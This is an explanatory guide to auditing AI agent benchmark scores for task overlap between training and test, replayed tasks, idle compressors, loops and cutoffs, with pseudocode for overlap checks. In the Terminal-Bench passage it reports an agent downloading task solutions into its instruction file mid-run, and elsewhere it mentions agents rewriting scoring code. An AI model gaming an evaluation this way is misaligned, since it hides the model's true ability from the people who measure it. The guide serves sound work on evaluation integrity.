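# Checking agent benchmark results for task overlap, duplicate runs, compression drift, loops and cutoffs

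## What an agent evaluation records and how its score can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads the state of an environment (a website, a code repository, a simulated kitchen), issues an action, reads the result and issues the next action. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a program that scores the results, and developers usually publish the average score to compare models. That score also depends on the software that runs the benchmark, which can have bugs. A task from the training data may reappear in the test. The program that sets up tasks may present the same task repeatedly under different names. A component that should shorten the agent's input may leave it almost unchanged, and an agent may get stuck repeating itself or run out of budget before finishing. The benchmark can still produce a normal-looking score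 when these things happen, so an evaluator has to check the records of individual runs to find the fault.

### From a task ID to a score

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Researchers also call it a rollout, an episode or, in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a trial. The trajectory of a run is the recorded sequence of its observations, actions and rewards. The harness is the code that starts tasks, calls the model, executes its actions and scores the outcome.

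WebShop, a simulated online shop, is an easy example to follow. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, stocked it with about 1.18 million products from amazon.com and had crowd workers write 12,087 shopping instructions, of which 500 serve as test tasks. One instruction asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. The harness identifies this task by its task ID, which in WebShop is the number of the instruction. To start a run, the harness passes the task ID to the environment adapter, the code that turns the ID into a starting state and carries observations and actions between the shop and the agent. The adapter looks up the instruction, opens the shop at its search page and gives the agent the instruction and the page as text.

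In WebShop, an agent can type a search query or click a button. The shop is deterministic, so the same click on the same page always leads to the same next page. Yao and colleagues print the eight actions one human shopper took. The shopper searched with the dimensions written out, opened a product, went back, searched for "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened another product, picked the size and the colour, and clicked Buy. A trained model took three actions: it searched with the wrong width (65 inches), opened a product and bought it without choosing any options.

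The purchase ends the run, and the grader computes a reward between 0 and 1:

$$r = t \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{A + O + 1}$$

Here $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of attributes and options that the instruction asks for, $a$ and $o$ are how many of them the purchase has, $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if not, and the type factor $t$ lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind. An instruction for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black-and-blue for under 90 dollars has two attributes, one option and a price, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled red pair for 80 dollars gets 3/4, or 0.75, if the type factor is 1. The human's shades earned 1.0 and the model's earned 0.2.

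A run usually stops because the agent decides it has finished or because it hits a limit on steps, time or cost (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). WebShop gives the reward when the agent clicks Buy, so a run that hits a limit just before that click has no purchase to grade. Expert human shoppers in WebShop visited 11.3 pages on average, but their longest trajectory went through 114. On other benchmarks, a run that hits a limit can still succeed. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software deployments, step or time limits ended 226 of 952 graded runs, and 123 of those 226 still counted as solved when the benchmark replayed them.

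The harness repeats the procedure for every test task and averages the results. The average fills one cell of a results table, for one environment, one model and one method. For WebShop, this average can be either the mean reward times 100 or the share of runs with a perfect reward. One 2022 model got 62.4 on the first and 28.7% on the second from the same test. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses the term *reporting rule* for the procedure that turns recorded runs into a published score, including how it handles failed runs.

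### The AGORA experiment and its four checks

In *AGORA*, Zhang and Sun (2026) describe an experiment that is open to all of the faults above, and they list a check for each. An agent's input normally includes its whole history, which on WebShop can pass 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers bill for) by the thirtieth step. Zhang and Sun's program, also called AGORA, shortens this history before each call to the model. It always keeps the instructions, the current observation and the two most recent steps. A small model, the scorer, rates the older steps for relevance, and AGORA adds the highest-rated ones until the result is a quarter of the original length, a nominal compression of 4×.

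To train the scorer, Zhang and Sun sampled an agent's next action several times with and without a given step in its history, and recorded how often the action changed. They collected 21,523 of these labels from 1,244 trajectories. The trajectories came from the same three environments they later used for testing, so the training and test tasks could overlap.

The environments were WebShop, ScienceWorld (science experiments in text form) and ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). Zhang and Sun paired each with three small commercial models, qwen3.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5-mini. They held out 30 test tasks per environment, allowed 30 steps per run and set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token. Their main results table compares ten methods, including no compression.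 That makes 90 cells and 2,700 runs, far more than most people would read by hand. The cell for qwen3.5-flash on ALFWorld without compression is .767 [.60, .90], which gives the mean reward followed by its 95% confidence interval. A mean of 0.767 is what 23 successes in 30 games would give.

An appendix lists four automated checks on every cell:

1. **Task-ID overlap:** the checking program compares the cell's 30 test IDs with the IDs of the 1,244 training trajectories and blocks the run if any ID is in both sets.
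2. **Duplicate trajectories:** it computes a hash of each trajectory (a short code that comes out the same for identical text) and takes equal hashes as a sign that the adapter ignored the task ID and replayed one state.
3. **Compression-ratio drift:** it compares the compression that the cell achieved with the 4× target and marks cells that fall outside a band.
4. **Loops and cutoffs:** it marks runs with five or more identical actions in a row and measures how often a model's response broke off in the middle.

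Only the ID check is a gate, which stops the evaluation if it fails. The other three are flags, so the evaluator publishes their results with the score and keeps the runs in the data. Zhang and Sun say this explicitly for compression drift and for loops and cutoffs. For duplicate trajectories, they name the bug that a match points to but do not say what happens to the cell.

It makes sense to treat task overlap and loops differently, at least because they are found at different times. An evaluator has the full list of task IDs before paying for any model calls, so stopping because of overlap costs nothing, and a test on tasks the scorer has already seen cannot show that it works on new ones. Loops can be found only after the agent has run, and they may accurately reflect how it behaves. Shridhar and colleagues observed in 2020 that a fully deterministic agent tends to repeat a failed action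 because the environment's reply to the failure contains nothing useful. Deleting such runs would often raise the score by removing failures.

### Why the average hides the fault

Suppose a results table lists a score of 0.70 with n = 30 runs. The agent may have solved 21 of 30 different tasks, or the adapter may have served ten tasks three times each and the agent solved the same seven every time. The table entry would be the same in both cases. At temperature 0, runs from the same starting state tend to come out alike, so the repeats in the second case add almost no information.

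A score of 0.70 is less precise when it comes from ten tasks than from 30 independent runs. For 30 independent runs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), about 0.084, and the 95% interval goes from roughly 0.54 to 0.86. For ten tasks, the standard error is 0.145 and the interval goes from 0.42 to 0.98. An evaluator who does not know about the repeats will publish the narrower interval. The 0.70 may also be wrong, since twenty of the tasks never ran and nobody knows whether they were harder. A cell with this fault can only score in multiples of 0.1, but a cell without the fault does so often enough that this is a weak clue.

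Averaging hides the other faults too. A WebShop run that buys the wrong item at step three, one that clicks the same button 25 times and one that hits the limit just before the purchase may each contribute a number close to zero. A compressor that removes nothing scores about the same as no compression, so it looks like a method that fully preserves quality. Errors can also offset one another. Overlap with the training data tends to raise a score and cutoffs tend to lower it, so a cell with both may look reasonable.

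Even careful evaluations can produce invalid results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. After paying for the runs, they found through automated log analysis that data leakage had invalidated the results of one agent program on an airline customer service benchmark. They excluded that program from their analysis.

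With an overlap, a replayed state or an idle compressor, the score does not measure what it is labelled as measuring, even if the agent is honest and the grader is right about every run. These faults differ from cheating, where an agent looks up the answers online or rewrites the scoring code, as in cases that Kirgis and colleagues collect. They also differ from bad graders, such as one Anthropic describes that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After repairs to the grading and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive agent program, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95%.

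### What the log has to contain

None of the four checks works on scores alone. Masters and colleagues want evaluators to publish a full record of each run, with the environment's configuration, its state at each step, the timing and the final status, and they found that none of 50 popular code repositories reports failed or skipped runs beside the score. The checks can manage with less:

| Field | Content | Use |
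|---|---|---|
| Task ID | The benchmark's own label for the task | Finding overlap with training; pairing compressed and uncompressed runs of one task |
| Seed | The number that fixes random choices in the setup | Telling a planned repeat from an accidental one |
| State fingerprint | A hash of the starting state or the first observation | Showing whether two runs began in the same place |
| Actions and observations, in order | The text of every step | Finding duplicates and loops |
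| Token counts | Input and output tokens of every model call, including calls by the compressor | Computing the compression achieved |
| Reason for ending | Own decision, or which limit; for the run and for each response | Finding cutoffs |

The fingerprint needs the most thought, because a hash of a task's opening text can be too coarse. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives an example of the opening text in ALFWorld. It begins "You are in the middle of a room", lists the objects in view, including an armchair and a coffee table, and then gives the task, which is to put a pillow in the armchair. ALFWorld has 3,553 training games in 120 rooms, and one of its test sets reuses combinations of room, object and chore from training with the objects in different places. Two different games could therefore open with the same words, and only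 a hash of the underlying state would separate them. In WebShop, all tasks share the same opening search page, so the hash has to include the instruction.

*AgentBench* (2023) already recorded why each run ended, using five outcomes: completed, context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action and task limit exceeded.

Current log formats differ in how much of this list they cover. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, covers it fairly well. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each logged run has a task ID, a number to distinguish planned repeats, all messages and events, token usage and the limit that halted the run, if one did. It has a field for the final state but no dedicated field for a fingerprint of the starting state. ATIF, a trajectory format that NVIDIA documents, has top-level fields for a session ID, the agent, the steps and final metrics,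 but none named for the task ID, the seed or the reason for ending, so an evaluator would have to put these in its free-form "extra" field. Anyone with the stored trajectory can add a missing hash of the first observation later, but the adapter generally has to supply a hash of the hidden starting state when the run begins.

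## Checking that no test task was used in training

The exact overlap check compares the IDs of the test tasks with the IDs of every task that helped shape the agent, and any shared ID is a reason to stop. Compiling the second set of IDs is the hard part.

### The procedure

1. Before collecting any trajectory, divide the benchmark's tasks into training, validation and test tasks. An evaluator who collects trajectories first has to pick test tasks from whatever is left, and the leftovers may be unusual, for example because the harness crashed on them.
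2. Write the ID lists to a file, the split manifest, with the dataset version and the rule or random seed behind the split. Compute a hash of the file and keep it somewhere else, such as in the evaluation code.
3. Put every ID in one canonical form.
4. When the evaluation starts, verify the hash, read the IDs of the tasks the harness is about to run, and intersect them with the IDs of the tasks that went into the agent.
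5. If the intersection is not empty, print the shared IDs and their source, and stop.

In pseudocode, with SHA-256 as the hash function:

```
manifest = read("split.json")
if sha256(manifest) != expected_hash: stop("split has changed")

test = { canonical(id) for id in harness.tasks_to_run }
if test != manifest.test_ids: stop("wrong test tasks")

for source in everything_that_shaped_the_agent:
    if source is empty or any item lacks task_ids: stop("missing IDs", source)
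    used = { canonical(id) for item in source for id in item.task_ids }
    if test ∩ used is not empty: stop(source, test ∩ used)
```

The canonical form matters because set operations match only identical IDs. If three programs save WebShop instruction 17 as the number 17, the text "17" and "webshop_017", a comparison finds no match. A workable form is the benchmark's name followed by its own label, without padding zeros or file paths. The dataset version should go in a separate field of the manifest. If it were part of the ID, the same task in versions 2.0 and 2.1 would count as two tasks, and the overlap would go undetected. The split's name belongs in the ID only if the benchmark numbers each split from zero, because then training task 17 and test task 17 are different tasks.

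A broken check can also produce an empty intersection. If the program reads the wrong field and gets a list of blanks, it finds no overlap and lets the evaluation run, so the pseudocode stops on missing IDs. Adding a known test ID to a copy of the training list is a useful way to confirm that the check stops the evaluation when it finds overlap.

Zhang and Sun store a precomputed split in a file named `eval_split_v2_disjoint.json`, and their auditing program recomputes the overlap each time it runs. All nine combinations of environment and model use the same scorer, so the program compares each combination's test IDs with the same 1,244 trajectory IDs.

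That comparison works only if each trajectory's ID is its task's ID or contains it in a form the program can extract. If a harness names trajectories by a counter or a timestamp, the check will find no shared IDs even when the tasks overlap. Storing the task ID as a separate field in every trajectory avoids this problem. Zhang and Sun split the scorer's training data into training and validation parts by trajectory, so no step is in both, but two trajectories of the same task could still end up in different parts. The validation result would then look too good, although the 30 test tasks would be unaffected.

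### Why the comparison runs again at start-up

A split that is disjoint when it is made can later overlap with the agent's data. *EMMA* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several agents that share a text memory built up on training tasks, and one of the paper's splits shows how such an overlap could happen. KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks in six domains, comes without a split, so Niu and colleagues make their own. They separate the easy from the hard tasks in each domain, sort each group by ID and assign every fifth task to training, which gives 28 training and 76 test tasks.

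This rule needs no random seed, but it depends on each task's position in the sort order. Suppose a group has twelve tasks, and the first, sixth and eleventh go to training. If the benchmark's publishers add a task that sorts to the front and someone regenerates the split, training gets the new task and the old fifth and tenth, while the old first, sixth and eleventh become test tasks. A memory built on the old split already holds lessons from those three. The new training and test lists don't overlap, so comparing them won't reveal the problem. The check has to compare the new test list with the task IDs logged during training.

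Niu and colleagues guard against this by generating each split once, from pinned versions of the source data. Their loader then checks the split's fingerprint and does not start the run if the fingerprint doesn't match.

A random seed reproduces a split only if the same tasks go in, in the same order, and the shuffling code has not changed. Storing the list of tasks in each part of the split is therefore safer than storing only the seed. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a method that searches for better harnesses automatically, for example, splits each of six benchmarks once with seed 42. For AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, this gives 105 validation and 210 test tasks.

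Renumbering tasks can cause the same problem. If a harness loads WebShop's instructions in a different order, number 17 refers to a different shopping request. Storing a hash of each task's text beside its ID in the manifest makes the change detectable.

Tasks can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They released the fixes as version 2.1, which raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points. An agent with notes from a version 2.0 task has still seen that task when tested on the repaired version. An evaluator should therefore use the version field to keep scores from different versions separate, but should still count two tasks with the same ID as an overlap when their versions differ.

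An evaluator needs to check both that the split's fingerprint matches the recorded one and that the training and test sets share no task IDs. A matching fingerprint shows that the split is unchanged, but the original split may itself have tasks in both sets. The ID check can find such tasks, but it wouldn't show whether someone had replaced thirty test tasks with easier ones.

### What counts as training for an agent

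Training a model means changing its weights, but information about test tasks can also reach an agent through its prompt, the files it reads, and choices its developers made. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the model never trained on the test tasks even if the agent was built or run with information from them.

| Source | Task IDs to collect |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The task of every trajectory that updated the weights |
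| Labels for a helper model | The task of every trajectory that supplied labels for a scorer or ranker |
| Few-shot examples | The task behind each demonstration in the prompt |
| Memories and skills | Every task that fed into the entry, including tasks the agent failed |
| Instruction files | Every task that anyone attempted before the last edit of the file |
| Choice of settings | Every task whose score helped to choose a prompt, threshold, tool or checkpoint |

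Fine-tuning data is a familiar way for test tasks to enter training. *NeoHorse-1* (2026), which presents a family of small agent models, started from between 100,000 and a million recorded trajectories. It screens every training candidate against its evaluation suites and deletes matching records from the training data. This is usually better than deleting the test tasks, which changes the benchmark and makes the score hard to compare with others.

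Helper models are easier to overlook. AGORA trained only its scorer on trajectories, so someone who asked just about the three commercial models would have missed the one component whose training could have included test tasks.

#### Few-shot examples

Kapoor and colleagues found a leak on their airline benchmark, TAU-bench. The benchmark's official few-shot agent, which is given worked examples in its prompt, loads those examples from a data file that contained actual test tasks. The researchers excluded the affected runs, which had cost about $1,000. This removed 12 combinations of model and agent program and 550 transcripts from their log analysis. They kept TAU-bench itself, which they also ran with a general-purpose agent program.

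This happened without any fine-tuning, and the faulty file came from the benchmark's makers. Checking the task IDs in the demonstration file would have been easy, provided that each demonstration carried its ID or someone had already traced it to a task.

#### Memories and skills

A memory store holds notes from earlier tasks, and a skill is a short written procedure that the agent can load when it seems relevant. One task can leave traces in several places. In a run of EMMA on logic puzzles, one failed puzzle led to a new skill, a new specialist agent and a rule for assigning future puzzles to that specialist. Two later memory entries restated the rule. An evaluator who deleted only the skill would leave the specialist, the rule and both memory entries in place. Each entry therefore needs a list of all the tasks that contributed to it, and an entry that merges older entries must include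 their lists.

The store also has to stay fixed during the test. Otherwise it can pass the check at the start and then fill up with test tasks, so the agent's second attempt at a task can use notes from its first. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which measures whether memory helps coding agents, has the agent build its memory on earlier tasks from a repository's history. It then makes the store read-only for three runs of each test task. Comparing hashes of the store from before and after the evaluation confirms that nothing changed it.

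Some researchers check what an entry contains instead of where it came from. EMMA rejects any edit that contains the reference answer or copies a 15-word span of the task's text. Niu and colleagues compared EMMA with four other methods for learning agents (ACE, GEPA, EvoMAS and ADAS) and found no leakage check in the papers that describe those four. Those methods don't necessarily leak, and all five used the same disjoint splits in this experiment.

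*SkillsBench* (2026) bars skills from containing task-specific filenames, constants, expected outputs or exact command sequences that solve a task, and uses an automated agent to check for violations. *SkillRevise* (2026) allows revisions to use a task's instructions, logs and test feedback, and forbids only finished skills that encode the answer. It checked a sample of the finished skills by hand.

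These content rules and the exact-ID check can give different results. A skill revised after someone watched the agent fail test task 17 may contain only good general advice. It would satisfy the content rules, but the ID check would stop the evaluation. The ID check is better when the score is meant to show performance on new tasks, because general advice chosen because it helped on task 17 still favours task 17. The content rules suit a benchmark that measures whether a well-chosen skill helps at all, where people write skills for a known class of tasks. They depend more on judgement and can miss a paraphrased answer.

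#### Instruction files

Coding agents commonly read a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of a task. If developers edit this file after looking at failed attempts, each edit may add information about those tasks. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports a more direct case. An agent called ForgeCode begins each task by writing its own AGENTS.md, and in multiple instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. The benchmark's team changed the score of those trials to 0. Checking the files before the run would not have caught this, because the agent wrote AGENTS.md during the run.

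Another entry on the same leaderboard, QuantFlow's Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder as part of its setup. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its own code for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. Here the tests were in place before the run, so the setup files belong in the inventory along with the instructions.

#### Tasks used to choose settings

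Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts on the same 30 tasks and reports the best score. No task text has entered the agent, but the winning prompt partly reflects luck on those tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, found that the final test score was below the best validation score from the search in 115 of 162 runs. The paper notes that the validation tasks may have been easier, so this result shows that the best validation score is optimistic but doesn't show why.

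*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tests this more directly. It splits the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for an automatic search over harnesses, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for the test. On the 34 test tasks, the winning harness gained 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The same kind of search had produced clear improvements when it was scored on the tasks it had optimised for. One task out of 34 is worth almost three points, so the test could have missed a small real gain, but probably not a large one.

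Validation tasks therefore belong on the forbidden list too. In *VERSE* (2026), another automatic search, the model that edits the harness receives the IDs of the validation tasks that its last edit fixed or broke. *VERSE* uses 110 training and 50 validation tasks from a coding benchmark's releases up to February 2026, and tests on 108 tasks from the March release. Splitting by date makes an accidental overlap less likely, but the ID check is quick and still worth running.

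AGORA's check is narrow by this standard because it covers only the scorer's labels. The fraction of history to keep, the number of recent steps to protect and the parsing rules for each environment are also settings, and any task used to choose them should be on the list.

### A worked example

An evaluator is testing whether a memory store helps a shopping agent on 30 WebShop tasks. The developer has fine-tuned the agent's model on 400 trajectories from 350 different instructions. The gate compares the 30 test IDs with the IDs of those 350 instructions, finds no match, and then checks the memory store.

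The store has 60 notes, and their source lists contain 52 different tasks. Three of these, numbers 17, 203 and 388, are test tasks. The developer had used them to debug the harness with the memory switched on, before anyone had set the train/test split. The gate prints "memory: 17, 203, 388" and stops.

Suppose the evaluator had checked only the fine-tuning data. The agent might have solved 18 of 30 tasks with the memory and 15 without it, an apparent gain of 10 percentage points. If the three additional successes were tasks 17, 203 and 388, which the memory already covered, the agent solved 15 of the other 27 tasks in both conditions. The method would have looked useful in the results table even though the memory produced no gain on those 27 tasks.

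To repair the store, the evaluator searches the source lists and finds four notes whose lists include a test task. One of these notes merges lessons from tasks 203 and 611. It is hard to tell which sentences came from which task, so the evaluator deletes the whole note along with the other three. The remaining 56 notes pass the gate.

The evaluator could instead replace the three test tasks, since no run has started. They should pick the new tasks by a rule that leaves no room for judgment, such as taking the next three in a shuffled list, and then compute a new hash for the manifest. If the test set is an established one that other people also report results on, cleaning the memory is better.

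### Why an overlap stops the evaluation

An evaluator could let the run go ahead and publish the overlap beside the score, as Zhang and Sun do with loops. This works poorly for overlap because it is usually impossible to tell afterwards how much of the score comes from the shared tasks. The example allows a correction only because each note lists its sources and the overlap is confined to three tasks. When the shared tasks are in fine-tuning data or scorer labels, their influence spreads through the weights and may also affect the agent's behaviour on related test tasks. Waiting until the scores are known also tempts the evaluator, who can then see whether dropping, replacing or keeping the affected tasks gives the better result.

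A gate needs complete ID lists, and an evaluator who tests another company's agent often cannot get them. Commercial models rarely come with a list of the tasks in their pretraining data. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) applies the same kind of leakage rule to skills as *SkillsBench*. Because collaborators own several of the skills, the paper describes each skill only by its purpose, so outside readers cannot repeat the check. In such cases a single "passed" would hide which sources were not checked, so the evaluator should give a result for each source, for example "fine-tuning: no overlap with 350 IDs; memory: no overlap after removing four notes; pretraining: unknown".

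Terminal-Bench accepts agents from outside developers. It now requires the trajectory of every passing trial, and an automated judge checks these trajectories for signs that the agent had obtained a solution. This check can also find problems that even a complete set of ID lists would miss, such as a test task that the agent has seen under a different ID.

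## Finding overlap that different task IDs conceal

If the exact-ID check finds nothing, no ID appears in both the training and test lists, but two tasks with different IDs can still be nearly the same. One WebShop instruction might ask for red sneakers and another for the same sneakers in blue. An agent that practised on the red pair has already learned which search brings up the product.

The sneakers are a problem if a developer claims that the agent can find unfamiliar products, but not if the developer claims only that the agent never saw these exact requests. An evaluator can test the broader claims by giving each task coarser labels and repeating the set comparison on those labels.

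| Level | What to compare | What zero overlap supports |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task IDs | The agent did not practise on these exact tasks |
| Text | Word sequences in the tasks and their files | It did not memorize the wording |
| Object or file | Product numbers, hashes of workbooks | It can work on material it has not handled before |
| Scene or repository | Rooms, websites, code repositories | It can work in new surroundings |
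| Template | The pattern behind each request | It can handle requests of a new form |
| Task family | The kind of work | It generalizes to new kinds of task |

A split can be strict at one level and loose at another. A household task can take place in a new room and still be a familiar chore, and a new form of request can concern a familiar website. Each level therefore needs its own comparison:

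```
for level in [object, scene, template, family]:
    known = { level(t) for t in training_tasks }
    hits  = [ t for t in test_tasks if level(t) in known ]
    record(level, len(hits), len(test_tasks))
```

Here `training_tasks` means every task that influenced the agent, including those used to create its few-shot examples and memories. The code counts affected test tasks instead of shared labels, because half the test set may come from one shared repository.

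Most benchmarks would fail at the family level, so evaluators shouldn't stop every evaluation that fails there. It is better to write down the claim before the run and stop only for a failure at the level the claim depends on. The evaluator can publish the overlap counts for the other levels with the score.

### Objects and files

Each WebShop instruction describes a target product, so tasks can be checked for overlap by product ID as well as instruction ID. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked both in *How Much, Then Where*, which tested a method for training agents by reinforcement learning, where a model's weights are adjusted according to rewards. They found that the 10,587 training instructions and 1,000 test instructions had no instruction IDs or product IDs in common. The trained agent bought the right product in 82.4% of test tasks.

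This is good evidence that the agent can find products it was never asked to find in training. But training and test runs use the same shop, so the agent may have opened some of these products during training while looking for something else. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to collect the product numbers from the pages in the training trajectories, because the task list doesn't contain them.

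Ma and colleagues also provide files that list every task ID in the split, with a checksum for each file. The lists help because a split's name can be ambiguous. They describe their 1,000 instructions as part of the standard test set, but the test set in the original WebShop paper has only 500.

For tasks built on files, the label can be a hash of the file's contents. *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's past runs into reusable rules, skills and helper agents. For SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet edits, the team divided 400 tasks into 80 for learning, 40 for development and 280 for testing, with no item IDs, workbook paths or workbook pairs shared between the sets. Separate paths are weaker evidence than separate contents, because someone may have saved the same workbook under two names. A content hash catches such copies, but it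 can miss a workbook that someone opened and saved again, because saving can change the file's bytes without changing any cells. The evaluator should therefore compare the extracted cells too.

File overlap is harder to exclude when the training files come from the public web. *GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates training tasks for agents that do office work. It picks an occupation and a work activity from O\*NET, a database of occupations. A search agent then finds a public case and downloads real files about it before a model writes the task and its grading criteria. *GraphForge* trains an agent on 2,169 of the resulting trajectories and tests it on GDPVal, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations.

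A crawler that gathers public documents could pick up the same annual report that a benchmark's author chose. PDFs appear in 96.7% of the *GraphForge* trajectories. Two downloads of one report may have different metadata and therefore different hashes, but comparing their extracted text would reveal the match. The O\*NET labels also allow a coarser comparison, in which an evaluator reports separate GDPVal scores for occupations that occur in the training data and those that don't.

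### Text

A common text check splits documents into n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, and looks for n-grams that a training text and a test text share. Thirteen words is a common length, because two people rarely write the same thirteen words in a row by accident. The check has four steps:

1. Remove text that every task contains, such as the harness's instructions or ALFWorld's opening sentence about standing in the middle of a room.
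2. Put the rest in lower case and strip punctuation and extra spaces.
3. Store all n-grams from the training texts, and look up each n-gram from the test texts.
4. Rank the pairs of documents by how many n-grams they share, and read the pairs at the top.

Someone has to read the top pairs because a long shared passage can be harmless. Two unrelated contracts may contain the same legal disclaimer, and two coding tasks may quote the same documentation.

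The check also misses a lot of overlap when the tasks are short. A text of *L* words has *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so a 25-word shopping instruction has 13 sequences of 13 words, all of which include the thirteenth word. If another instruction differs only in that word, say "red" in place of "blue", the two share no 13-gram and the check reports no overlap.

Shorter sequences reduce the effect of replacing one word. The same instruction has 21 sequences of five words, and replacing the thirteenth word changes five of them. The two versions share 16 of 26 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.62. But short sequences produce more accidental matches, particularly in a benchmark where every instruction ends with a phrase about the price.

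Another option is to replace numbers, colours and product names with placeholders before comparing instructions. Instructions that differ only in saying "red" or "blue" then become identical. This works well for tasks that a program generated from templates, and the groups of identical texts can serve as template labels when the benchmark doesn't provide any.

None of these checks catches a thorough paraphrase. For that, an evaluator can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings also match tasks that have the same topic but different solutions, so I would use them to choose which pairs a person should read, not to delete anything automatically.

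### Scenes and repositories

ALFWorld splits its test games by scene. The "seen" games take place in rooms from the training games, and the "unseen" games take place in new rooms. Both sets use the same six kinds of chore, so a high score on the unseen games shows that an agent can do familiar kinds of chore in new rooms.

Researchers don't always keep to this split. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to repair an agent's harness after reading its failed runs. Their 500 ALFWorld test tasks consist of all 109 from an official test split and 391 sampled from a pool named `train_valid`. The rest of that pool supplied their training and validation tasks. They divided the tasks before collecting any trajectories, and no task ID appears in both the training and test sets. However, 78% of the test tasks come from the same pool as the training tasks and very likely share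 rooms with them.

The repaired harness raised the agent's success on this test set from 40.6% to 53.2%, or from 203 tasks to 266. In principle, all 63 additional successes could be among the 391 tasks from the training pool. There is no sign that they are, and the repair model's prompt prohibits encoding answers or identifiers of particular tasks. Separate scores for these 391 tasks and the other 109 would show how far the gain carries over to the official test games.

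For coding agents, the repository is the equivalent of the room. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modifies training environments to exercise an agent's weaknesses. It takes 100 training tasks from SWE-bench Lite and tests on the 407 issues in SWE-bench Verified that are not in Lite. Both sets are selections from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. Verified has 500 issues, so this rule removed 93 that are also in Lite.

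All SWE-bench issues come from 12 Python repositories, so the 100 training issues and the 407 test issues almost certainly have repositories in common. Skills from the modified environments raised the agent's success from 47.7% to 52.6%. That gain was measured on new issues, and testing on new repositories would require a different split. Checking for shared repositories takes a few lines of code, because each SWE-bench task ID begins with the repository's name.

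Knowing a repository can legitimately help an agent, which may have learned where the tests are and how to run them. A company that wants an agent for its own code would want it to learn this. But when training and test tasks share a repository, the training tasks can also leak solutions. SWE-bench gives the agent the code as it stood before someone fixed the issue. If a training issue dates from 2021 and a test issue from 2019, the 2021 code normally contains the 2019 fix, and the agent may have read it during training. Splitting by repository prevents this, as does training only on issues older than every test issue from the same repository.

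### Templates and families

A template is a pattern with slots, such as "find the cheapest [item] with at least [number] reviews". *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks with screenshots, by template to keep variants of the same request from appearing in both training and test. It splits each website's tasks separately, giving 437 training tasks and 201 test tasks in total. The test therefore covers new templates on familiar websites.

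#### The same 100 tasks under two splits

For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, numbered 1 to 100, with five from each of 20 templates. An evaluator picks 70 tasks at random for training and keeps the other 30 for the test. No ID is in both sets, so the exact-ID check passes.

A test task has a new template only if its four siblings also ended up in the test set. The probability of that is

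$$\frac{29}{99}\cdot\frac{28}{98}\cdot\frac{27}{97}\cdot\frac{26}{96} \approx 0.006$$

Over 30 test tasks, this gives an expected 0.2 tasks whose template is absent from training. In a typical random split, all 30 test tasks share a template with a training task, so they all fail the template check. To pass it, the evaluator can assign 14 whole templates to training and six to the test, which again gives 70 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

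An agent that completes 90% of tasks from templates it has practised and 50% of tasks from new ones would score about 27 out of 30 under the random split and 15 out of 30 under the template split. Both scores are correct, but a shop whose customers make the same few kinds of request every day would care about the first, while a developer who claims that the agent can handle new requests has to report the second.

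#### Splits by variation and by family

ScienceWorld's tasks have a type, such as boiling a substance, and a variation, which determines the objects and the layout of the world. Ma and colleagues use the same task types for training and testing, but different variations. Their test set has six episodes for each of 90 combinations of 30 task types and three difficulty levels, or 540 episodes in total, and their training set has 18 episodes for each combination. Their main model's 48.9% success rate therefore measures its performance on new variations of task types from its training set.

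They disclose this sharing, but their description of ALFWorld is less clear. They write that the training and test games share no instruction templates, but their table lists the same six chores in both sets. For example, 610 training games and 31 test games involve cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The statement is true only if "template" means a particular combination of object, receptacle and layout. In the sense used here, "put a clean [object] in [place]" is one template, and it appears in both sets. An evaluator who reports a template split should therefore print a few of the templates.

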